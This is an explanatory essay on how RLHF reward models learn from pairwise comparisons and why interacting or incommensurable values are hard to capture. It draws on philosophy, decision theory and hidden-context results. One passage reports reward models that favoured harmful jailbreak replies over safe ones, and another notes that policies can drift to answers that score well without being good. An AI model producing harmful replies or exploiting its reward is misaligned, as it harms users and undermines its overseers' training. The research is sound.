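# Training AI on human feedback when many values interact

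## How comparisons train a model, and how considerations interact

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to build an automatic scorer, then train the model to write answers that score well. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or striking the right tone. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic and Meta have used it for their models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he was still revising in November 2026, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that now also includes training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

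Most judgments of an answer depend on several considerations. A reply to a worried patient may be accurate, kind, both, or neither, and the value of its kindness may depend on its accuracy. A choice between two replies conveys very little of this information.

### From a choice to a trained model

Training starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it to imitate good example answers. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and an annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, chooses between them. This choice is called a pairwise comparison. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI annotators used for the latest models.

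The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred the longer reply.

This work was modest in scale at first. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper whose recipe ChatGPT followed, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The team used 33,000 prompts at this stage.

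Next, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is normally a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with choices, they almost always use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

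P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that the annotator prefers either answer. A score gap of 1 implies a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 implies 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

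The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score has no natural zero. A high-scoring answer would probably beat others but may still be bad. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. The formula also gives each answer one fixed score for its prompt, which rules out circular preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) observes that no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

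In the last step, developers train the policy, the model that actually writes the answers. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the policy's answers have drifted, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that wanders far enough will find answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. Whatever the reward model has got wrong about the annotators' values goes straight into the policy.

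Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that each reward function has exactly one best policy under the penalized objective above. Inverting this relation gives a score for any answer under any policy. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when both answers share one. The method puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It is simpler and takes less computation, but it fits the same formula to the same choices, so it starts with exactly the same information about values.

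### What a choice leaves out

A training record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the preference. In the South African example, the preferred answer had the right name, but it was also longer and more cautious, and it advised the user to check. Any of these differences could explain the choice, though a person reading the exchange will assume that the right name was the main reason. A reward model that favored length would predict this choice as well as one that favored correctness. Only other comparisons, in which the correct answer is not the longer one, can separate the two explanations.

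Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that selecting one response over another "fails to capture the rationale behind preference decisions" and hides how the annotator balanced conflicting principles. In their example, a user feels tired and cannot concentrate, and three principles apply: be accurate, refer to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. Annotators who rank these differently prefer different replies, but a dataset would show only which reply each of them picked. Researchers who want the reasons have to reconstruct them. In one method, described in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), researchers show a language model the two answers and the choice and have it guess what the person liked.

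Even the strength of a preference tends to get lost. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early annotators marked their choices on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, and the developers reduced each mark to a winner and a loser before training. The choice itself may also be mistaken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rewards a confident answer that is wrong.

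In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things a single score has to absorb. A single score can do this if a person's values, however complicated, lead to consistent overall verdicts, because some assignment of numbers to answers will then reproduce those verdicts. The hard part is finding the right numbers for answers that no annotator has seen, which depends on how the values interact.

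### Additive values and interactions

A consideration is one thing that counts for or against an answer, such as accuracy. Its weight is how much it changes the answer's overall value. A value system is a set of considerations and the way they combine into an overall judgment. A tradeoff is a choice in which each option is better on some consideration.

The simplest way to combine considerations is to add them up. In an additive value system, each consideration contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. Analysts who help people choose between options with several criteria have long worked this way. For example, *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) adds up each option's performance on every criterion and uses pairwise judgments to calibrate the result. Two considerations interact when the contribution of one depends on the other.

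Suppose a patient writes that climbing stairs has begun to give him chest pain. A reply can be accurate (it tells him what the pain may mean) or not, and reassuring or not. The third column gives the true value we assume for each of the four kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | Example | True value | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | "Hard to say. Bodies are complicated." | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate only | "This can be a sign of heart disease. See a doctor promptly." | 2 | 2 |
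| Accurate and reassuring | The same, with "Doctors can often treat it well." | 3 | 3 |
| Reassuring only | "It's nothing. Get some rest." | −1 | 1 |

An additive model can fit the first three rows perfectly. Accuracy alone raises the value from 0 to 2, so accuracy is worth 2. Adding reassurance raises it from 2 to 3, so reassurance is worth 1. But the model scores false reassurance at +1, above the empty reply, although false reassurance is the worst of the four replies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that an annotator will choose false reassurance over the empty reply 73% of the time, while the true values imply 27%.

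The additive model lacks an interaction term. A reply's true value is the sum of 2 for accuracy, −1 for reassurance, and an interaction of 2 if it has both. Reassurance therefore adds 1 to the value of an accurate reply and subtracts 1 from the value of an inaccurate one.

This mistake is easy to miss because the additive model correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of replies, an accuracy of 83%. It even gets the obvious tradeoff right, scoring the blunt accurate reply at 2 and the false comfort at 1. But a policy that has not learned what chest pain on the stairs means cannot produce either accurate reply, and of the two that remain, the additive model gives the harmful one the higher score.

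More data is of limited help if the model has to stay additive. If the comparisons also include false reassurance, and annotators judge every pair equally often, the best-fitting weight for reassurance is exactly 0, a compromise between the case where it helps and the case where it hurts. The model then scores false comfort the same as an empty reply, and a blunt truth the same as a kind one. Putting accuracy strictly first does not solve the problem either. Two inaccurate replies tie on accuracy, so reassurance decides between them and the false comfort again ranks higher.

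Real reward models do not have to be additive. The final layer computes a weighted sum of features that the network has learned, and Liu and colleagues count 4,096 of these features in the smallest model of Meta's first LLaMA series. The features need not correspond to "accuracy" or "reassurance", and one of them could respond specifically to false comfort. The example therefore does not prove that RLHF must fail, but it does show that the comparisons have to include pairs in which reassurance is false, judged by annotators who notice that it is false. Without such comparisons, the reward model must extrapolate, and simple addition is one natural way to do so.

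Interactions also appear in developers' instructions to annotators. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. The more helpful answer could still win if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. Fixed weights can roughly handle the first two conditions, which concern the size of each gap, but not the third. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the stakes are the same for both and cancel out in an additive score. High stakes can change which answer wins only by changing how much truthfulness counts. When collecting training data, the same team had told annotators to put helpfulness first and left the harder balance to future work.

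### Number, interaction and disagreement

People who doubt that comparisons can convey human values often have different problems in mind. One is the number of considerations. An additive system with fifty considerations needs fifty weights, and the comparisons have to vary enough to determine each one. More data can solve this problem.

Interaction is a separate problem from the number of considerations. An additive model can fail with only two considerations if they interact, as the patient's case shows. But the two problems compound each other, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of considerations.

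Annotators also often disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers judging the same pairs agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from people noticing different things rather than from settled differences in values. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also reports significant disagreement between annotators who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent.

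Disagreement among annotators would be a problem even if everyone's values were additive. It matters here because a group of people with different fixed weights can produce the same data as one person whose weights shift with circumstances. If 73 of 100 annotators pick answer A, the Bradley–Terry model infers a score gap of about 1, whether each of them was 73% sure or 73 of them always favor A and 27 always favor B. The reward model can't distinguish these cases because its training data omits hidden context, which includes who made each judgment and any other unrecorded influence on it.

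The question is whether pairwise comparisons can convey a value system in which many considerations bear on each case and the weight of one depends on the others. Part of this question is philosophical, because it depends on whether values can be added together and whether, for any two options, one must be better or the two must be equal. Mathematics can establish what comparisons would reveal given unlimited data and flawless annotators. Real annotators are not flawless, and psychologists have studied how people judge cases with many factors. Audits of preference datasets provide evidence about whether they contain the comparisons that would show how considerations interact, and tests of reward models about what those models learned from the data. Some researchers have changed the training, for example by scoring each consideration separately, and others have studied how trained models behave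 when values conflict.

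## Philosophical arguments about adding up and comparing values

Philosophers have questioned both whether values add up and whether every pair of options can be ranked. These doubts are independent, although writers on AI often conflate them. A person whose considerations interact may still have a definite opinion about every pair of answers, and comparisons can record those opinions. But even someone who keeps honesty and kindness entirely separate may have no opinion to record about some pairs, because nothing settles how much honesty is worth how much kindness.

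### Considerations that change each other's weight

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975 James Rachels used this method to compare killing with letting someone die. In one case, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. In the other, Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

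Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the inference. His argument has four steps:

1. Rachels moves from one pair of cases to all of them. He must assume that a factor which matters at all makes a difference in every pair where it alone varies.
2. This presupposes that an act's moral status is a sum to which each factor makes a separate contribution.
3. Factors might combine in some other way.
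4. So a pair in which killing makes no difference does not show that it never makes one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two of Kagan's reasons for doubting that moral factors add up. He asks why the rule should be addition rather than, say, multiplication, in which a factor makes no difference whenever another factor is zero. He also notes that a different pair of cases, alike except that one is a killing and the other a letting die, can make the killing seem far worse. If Rachels's pair were enough to prove that killing is no worse than letting die, this pair would be enough to prove the opposite. Both conclusions can't be true, so neither pair can support a general one.

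Philosophers still argue about such pairs. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, holds that when two pairs prompt conflicting intuitions, at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. That follows if the intuitions are about killing in general. If they are only about those particular cases, both can be right, provided that killing matters more in some circumstances than in others.

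The chest-pain example has the same trap: someone who compares only the two accurate replies will conclude that reassurance always helps.

Jonathan Dancy generalized the point to all reasons for action. On his view, called holism, a consideration that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. He argues against picturing reasons as items on a kitchen scale, where butter weighs the same whatever else is in the pan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. A receptive audience enables the humor to be a reason for making the remark. If the remark is also offensive, the humor may count for nothing, rather than merely being outweighed. If the mood is unduly somber, the humor may count for more. *A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker 2022) takes from Dancy the example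 of a promise, which is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if it was coerced.

Keeling proves in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that no choice of fixed weights can reproduce some patterns of this sort. One of his examples, which comes from John Horty, is about going for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason to stay in, but rain makes heat more bearable. Suppose the runner should go if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and should otherwise stay in. Let each factor count as +1 when present and −1 when absent, let heat have weight a and rain weight b, and let the runner go when the weighted sum is at least zero. Heat without rain must produce a negative sum, so a − b < 0. Rain without heat must too, so b − a < 0. But these two sums add up to zero, so they can't both be negative. The problem is well known in machine learning, where a network that only adds up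 weighted inputs cannot learn this pattern, though one with an intermediate layer can.

### Redescribing the considerations

Defenders of addition usually reply that the list of considerations was wrong. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz likes riding his bike and listening to music, but not doing both at once. He also cares about being able to focus, which explains the apparent interaction. Kant allegedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Schwarz suggests that the missing consideration is getting what one deserves, and that the values add up once it is included.

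The same method works for the chest-pain example. Accuracy is still worth 2, but "true reassurance", worth 1, and "false reassurance", worth −1, replace reassurance. The four replies then score 0, 2, 3 and −1, which match their true values.

Keeling grants that redescription can handle cases like the runner's, and offers a dilemma that is meant to hold even so. Under his coding, a rule that says to act when the sum is at least zero can handle cases where either of two reasons is enough, but not cases where both are needed. A rule that requires a sum above zero can handle the second kind of case but not the first. He argues that no plausible change to the additive model avoids this. The dilemma applies less to reward models, because comparing two scores doesn't require either to reach zero.

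*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) shows that for any non-additive way of valuing whole situations, one can construct an additive redescription that agrees with it almost completely, though the parts may be strange. In the chest-pain example, they could be "not an empty reply" (worth 4/3), "not accurate only" (−2/3), "not both accurate and reassuring" (−5/3) and "not reassuring only" (7/3). Each reply has three of these parts, and they sum to its true value. For false comfort, the sum is 4/3 − 2/3 − 5/3 = −1. Brown concludes that additivity hardly matters where only wholes can exist on their own, and annotators do judge whole answers.

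But this construction uses four numbers to describe four kinds of reply, so it simplifies nothing. Twenty yes-or-no considerations have 1,048,576 combinations. A learner that needs a separate number for each combination has memorized verdicts and can't predict the verdict on a new one. Schwarz allows that, if all else fails, one could treat each complete description as a single consideration, but he thinks most value systems are not like that. Philosophers have a related worry about treating a reason together with all its enablers and defeaters as one "whole" reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes may seldom recur. That would be a serious problem for a reward model, because it can only learn from what recurs.

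Tucker keeps the familiar considerations but adds up their weights only after context has set them. Suppose that helping Bert or Ernie alone has a weight of 10, and helping both has a weight of 18. Addition seems to fail because the total is less than 20, but we can conclude that each benefit weighs 9 when both are available. Holism is then compatible with addition, and the learner has to find out how context sets the weights.

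Whether that job is feasible depends on how regular the interactions are. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Dancy thinks that if holism is true, any exceptionless moral principles would be "cosmic accidents". Selim Berker objects that if no finite rule connects reasons to verdicts, it is hard to say what "counting in favor" means. However, a reward model needs only enough regularity for old judgments to predict new ones, not exceptionless principles, and Dancy's arguments do not rule out that much regularity.

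### Options that have no ranking

A student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the case to explain incommensurability, which holds between two options when neither is better and they are not equally good either. The standard way to detect it is the small-improvement test:

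1. Joining is not better than staying, and staying is not better than joining.
2. Joining and contributing slightly more to the fight is better than just joining.
3. Joining and contributing slightly more is still not better than staying.
4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would also be better than staying.
5. So joining and staying are not equally good.

If two job offers were equally good, an extra euro a month would decide between them. An improvement that small doesn't settle the student's choice.

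Ruth Chang, whose work Wang draws on, describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. Whether we call this parity or a gap in the ranking makes no difference for scoring.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because one option may be better even if the student can't tell which. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think all hard choices are like this. Wang replies that the student could know exactly how much he would contribute and how much his mother would suffer, and still find the choice hard. This reply appeals to intuition, and Wang does not try to refute the epistemicists. John Broome instead thinks such choices are hard because "better" is vague in these cases. Philosophers who disagree about the cause can still accept that people are often left without a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*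 (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

### What a single score can represent

A single score can reproduce any complete and consistent ranking of a finite set of options, including ties, if each option's score is the number of options ranked below it. In the chest-pain example, the accurate and reassuring reply ranks above three others and scores 3, the blunt accurate reply scores 2, the empty reply scores 1, and the falsely comforting reply scores 0. This works however the person arrived at the ranking, even if the values behind it interact very strongly.

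Sartre's student is different, because no set of scores fits his comparisons. Joining with the small improvement is better than plain joining, but neither version of joining is better or worse than staying. Counting wins gives the improved option 1 and the other two 0, which puts it above staying, and the student doesn't accept that. Any other scores would also put it above staying, because joining and staying need the same score if neither is better, and the improved option needs a higher score than joining.

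Scores with a tolerance can represent one improvement that leaves the choice unsettled, but not two. Suppose any difference of 1 or less counts as no preference. Scoring joining at 0, staying at 0.75 and improved joining at 1.5 then gives all three verdicts correctly. But if a second improvement, also worth more than 1, still doesn't settle the choice, the best version of joining scores more than 2 above plain joining, and no score for staying can be within 1 of both.

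### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use these ideas to argue against what they call the preferentist approach to AI, a cluster of views holding that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents should do so, and that AI should satisfy the preferences of one person or of many. They count RLHF and direct preference optimization among its products. Their example of a gap is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If such gaps are real, a single score can at best approximate what that person cares about.

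They also object that a preference orders two options without giving the reasons, so it is a poor guide to options that nobody has compared. In their alternative model of human decisions, people evaluate the options on each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. Some options may stay unranked. They accept that any useful representation has to be compact, since a bare list of comparisons gives little guidance in a new situation. They think learned rewards suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For general assistants, they would replace preferences with standards for what a good assistant does. Wang answers that these standards can also produce incommensurable options.

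Wang's own argument is that we cannot tell from someone's choice alone how they arrived at it. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon, may have found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. The recorded data are the same in all three cases.

For a single choice this is clearly right, but repeated choices can reveal more. Suppose an annotator splits evenly between A and B, picks a slightly improved A over the original 95% of the time, and still splits evenly between the improved A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model the improved A should beat B 95% of the time, so no scores fit these choices, and the annotator cannot have regarded A and B as exactly equal. Wang thinks it impractical to ask people directly whether options are incommensurable, because few know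 the concept, but this test asks them only to choose. However, the test doesn't separate incommensurability from uncertainty, so Wang's conclusion still holds in that narrower form. An annotator who is bad at comparing very different answers but good at comparing similar ones would produce the same numbers.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also object that preferences leave out reasons, and they find a related weakness in written principles. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle "be helpful" does not settle whether the AI should supply them, refuse or explain the concepts. Principles also interact, so knowing how a system behaves under two of them does not show how it will behave when developers add another.

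Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which represent values together with their justifications and their relations to one another. When honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. This is a redescription in Schwarz's sense, and it may have the advantage of carrying over to new cases. Some of the work they describe elicits values by asking people what they would attend to in a particular context. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. They also point out that, whatever the method, nobody can ask about every pair of options, so whoever picks the comparisons needs some prior idea of which values are involved. To find out whether someone values integrity, one has to ask about cases where the truth is unkind or keeping a promise means giving something up.

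*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) takes the most pessimistic view. Following Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for better data to find. On this view, training a reward model on many annotators' choices settles real conflicts by counting votes. Spizzirri adds that facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, and that deployed AI changes the world for which developers specified its values. The paper relies on Berlin's authority for the claim about weights and does little to defend it. Spizzirri grants that the argument doesn't rule out every possible fixed specification.

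### A system has to act anyway

One reply to the arguments from incommensurability is that an AI model must give a user some response, even if it is a refusal. Keeping several scores separate therefore only postpones the problem. Spizzirri argues that when the system acts, it must still apply some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. A single score provides a way to choose, and if neither option is better, the one chosen isn't worse.

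A fixed score even has an advantage over picking afresh each time, because it prevents a series of swaps that leaves the system with something worse than it started with. A system that picks afresh, and has no preference between the improved A and B or between B and plain A, might swap the improved A for B and then B for plain A.

The reply works well for small choices, because nobody is wronged if a travel assistant picks Lisbon by chance. Wang accepts that stopping to consult a human would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be dangerous. Wang also accepts that people have long let ordinary software make choices without requiring it to recognize incommensurable options. But tossing a coin for Sartre's student seems wrong, and the need to act does not explain how a system should distinguish his choice from the choice of a holiday.

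The reply also leaves open where the weighting comes from. Suppose annotators have no real preference between a blunt answer and a gentle one, but 62% happen to pick the blunt one. A reward model will learn a score gap of 0.5. If β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, the best policy under the training objective multiplies the odds of the blunt answer over the gentle one by e^5, or about 148. A slight tilt in arbitrary choices becomes a nearly fixed habit in similar conversations, and the need to answer one user does not justify giving every user the same answer.

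Wang suggests detecting such cases by keeping several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. Say a blunt answer rates 6 for honesty and 2 for gentleness, and a gentle answer the reverse. A model that puts 60% of the weight on honesty scores the blunt answer higher, 4.4 to 3.6, and one that puts 40% on honesty reverses those scores. Raising the blunt answer's honesty to 6.5 doesn't change either ranking, so the pair passes the small-improvement test. Both models rank the blunt answer higher only once its honesty exceeds 8. Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it. Someone would still have to decide which weightings are permissible, and the comparisons don't contain that information either.

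Detecting a hard choice is useful because the model can then describe both options, ask what matters most to the user or leave the decision to them, instead of picking a side. Ordinary comparisons can reward these replies, since annotators can prefer them to a one-sided answer. But annotators will reward them when they are appropriate only if they notice that a choice is hard and the developers have included such a reply among the answers to compare.

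## Mathematical results on what comparisons can reveal

Suppose k considerations bear on an answer, and each is either present or absent. An additive value system then has k weights to learn. Letting every pair of considerations interact adds k(k − 1)/2 weights, and letting every group of any size have its own effect brings the total to 2^k − 1.

| Considerations | Additive | With all pairs | Unrestricted |
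|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | about 10^15 |

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2^n value systems. Ten considerations, each either present or absent, make 1,024 kinds of answer, which can be ranked in about 2^8,769 ways. Recovering an arbitrary ranking therefore takes at least about 8,770 comparisons, even if the annotator never makes a mistake. If each consideration instead adds a fixed weight to an answer's score, at most about 2^116 rankings are possible, and the same argument gives a lower bound of fewer than 120 comparisons.

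Nearly 9,000 comparisons is not many for RLHF, but the minimum is over 19 million for twenty considerations, and no dataset could come close to the minimum for fifty. Comparisons alone can't convey a value system in which every combination of considerations is a special case. Probably nobody has such a value system, so the practical question is how much structure a learner can safely assume.

### When adding is legitimate

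Adding is valid when a person cares how likely each consideration is to be present, but not which considerations occur together. Gambles can test this. For the patient with chest pain, suppose one coin toss decides between the accurate, reassuring reply and the empty one, and another decides between the blunt truth and the false comfort. Both tosses give him a 50% chance of accuracy and a 50% chance of reassurance, so an additive system must value them equally. But under the values assumed earlier, the first toss, which keeps accuracy and reassurance together, is worth 1.5 on average, while the second is worth 0.5.

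Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, describe weaker conditions. If a person's preferences about every group of considerations stay the same whatever the levels of the others, the overall value is either a sum of separate terms or a product of them. If this holds only for each consideration by itself, the formula needs a coefficient for every group, which means 2^k − 1 coefficients for k considerations. Analysts usually abandon that formula when there are more than three considerations, and Ha and Haddawy suspect that analysts often assume the stronger condition even when the evidence is against it. The chest-pain case doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because reassurance is good in one reply and bad in another.

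They also show that without additivity, a policy can have a higher average score on every consideration and still be worse overall. Suppose one policy gives the accurate, reassuring reply half the time and the empty reply half the time, for an average value of 1.5. Another gives the blunt truth 45% of the time, false comfort 45% of the time and the best reply 10% of the time. Its rates of accuracy and reassurance are both 55%, compared with 50% for the first policy, but its average value is only 0.75. A developer who tracked the two rates separately would think the second policy was an improvement.

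Some useful models fall between a plain sum and a separate number for every combination. Generalized additive independence, for example, adds up the values of small groups of considerations, and the groups may overlap. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives the example of a diner whose preference between red and white wine depends on the main course. Wine and main course therefore need a joint term, but dessert may not. If ten considerations form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbors, 19 numbers are enough. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) proves that every value system has a graph that shows exactly which considerations are independent of which, though someone still has to find that graph.

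Because the terms overlap, the value of the main course could belong to its joint term with the wine or to its joint term with the dessert, and any division between the two gives the same totals. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) points out that the same values can therefore be split up in infinitely many ways, so it makes little sense to ask someone for the value of one term. A theorem by Peter Fishburn avoids this problem by expressing the value of any outcome through the values of certain other complete outcomes. Annotators also avoid it, because they judge complete answers.

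Another approach is to add interactions only where they are needed to fit the data. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ranking of all 16 subsets of four items in which three of the items clash. A model with every interaction of up to three items has 14 parameters, but weights of 10, 12, 13 and 14 for the items and a penalty of 49 for the clashing trio reproduce the ranking with only five. The paper also cites an algorithm that learns in a reasonable time if the size of the largest interacting group has a known limit. With fifty considerations and interactions among at most three, there are 20,875 parameters to learn instead of about 10^15.

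Their method makes a prediction only when all the simplest models that fit the data agree on it. Suppose an annotator has compared the three chest-pain replies other than the false comfort. The additive model described earlier fits these choices and ranks false comfort above the empty reply. A model with one weight for accuracy and one for accuracy and reassurance together fits them just as well, but scores the two inaccurate replies equally. If simplicity means having few terms, the method would correctly decline to predict. If it means having few interactions, the method would wrongly rank false comfort above the empty reply. An ordinary reward model cannot decline, so it gives the false comfort a score in either case.

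### Hidden context and the Borda count

These counts assume that no hidden context influenced the choices, but an annotator may have been thinking of a frail patient or following an instruction to look only for harm. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to such choices, the resulting scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the other answers, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This result assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair, and a learner that can give each answer any score.

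Fitting a Bradley–Terry model stops when no small change to a score would improve the fit. At that point, each answer's predicted win rates against all its opponents have the same total as its actual win rates. A higher-scoring answer has higher predicted win rates, so its actual win rates must also have a higher total.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Answer A describes a fast method involving gasoline, B a slower and safer method, and C suggests leaving the nest alone. Annotators judge 60% of the comparisons for helpfulness, ranking the answers A, B, C. They judge the other 40% for harmlessness, ranking them B, C, A, with C below B because leaving the nest alone risks stings. The training data do not record which standard applied.

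| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gasoline) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (safer method) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (leave it alone) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the top score, and the fitted model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although A beats B 60 to 40. C should not affect the choice between A and B, since B is better than C by both standards, but removing C makes A the winner.

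Most people would want the gasoline answer to lose, but it would have won if the third answer had been a sloppier version of the gasoline method, less helpful than A but more helpful than B, and the most harmful of the three. A would then win 80% of its comparisons on average, and B only 40%. The outcome depends on which answers the developers happened to sample and how many comparisons they assigned to each standard, not on anyone's judgment of how much danger should count against speed.

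Comparisons with hidden context also don't show how strong preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that including the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and +20 points to the other 20%. Its average value is +3.2, but 80% of users would prefer the answer without it. If it were worth only +2 points to the 20%, the average value would be −0.4, and the comparisons would be exactly the same. So no algorithm can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many it has. The same would be true if a single annotator had a vulnerable reader in mind 20% of the time.

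A counterpart to the theorem shows that the scores do rank answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every answer and that noise is reasonably well behaved. Errors from merely careless annotators could meet this condition. Interactions between values generally violate it, because an unrecorded consideration then changes the value of some answers more than others.

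Siththaranjan and colleagues observed this effect in a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, and one trained on the helpfulness half did so for 52.4%. A model trained on both halves did so for 25.1%. The researchers also trained a model that gave each answer a range of scores, which could be wide where the two standards conflicted. Ranking answers by the bottom of this range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The range helped detect the conflict, but the researchers chose to favor its cautious end.

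When developers know the context, they can record it. A reward model that is given the applicable standard as an input can learn a different score for each standard, but this does not work for context that nobody noticed.

### Differences that are hard to see

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies a form of hidden context that is likely in any long comparison, namely how much of the relevant difference the annotator took in. The model uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing one answer divided by the chance of choosing the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds equal the score gap. Xing instead assumes that

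log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

where the values are those the annotator would assign after full consideration. Attention is a multiplier that can differ from one pair to the next, and the default covers habits such as picking the answer shown first. The equation is loosely based on an economic theory in which people spend effort on information only when it is worth the cost, though Xing does not derive it from that theory in general.

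Suppose that 55% of annotators choose A, which means log odds of about 0.2. With no default, the two responses may differ in value by only 0.2, with annotators giving them full attention (a multiplier of 1). They may also differ by 4, with a multiplier of only 0.05 because the decisive point is a wrong dosage in the sixth paragraph. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a small gap in both cases. This is a particular problem when values interact, because whether one consideration matters may depend on another that is hard to check. For example, an annotator can easily see that a response is reassuring, but needs some medical knowledge to see that the reassurance is false.

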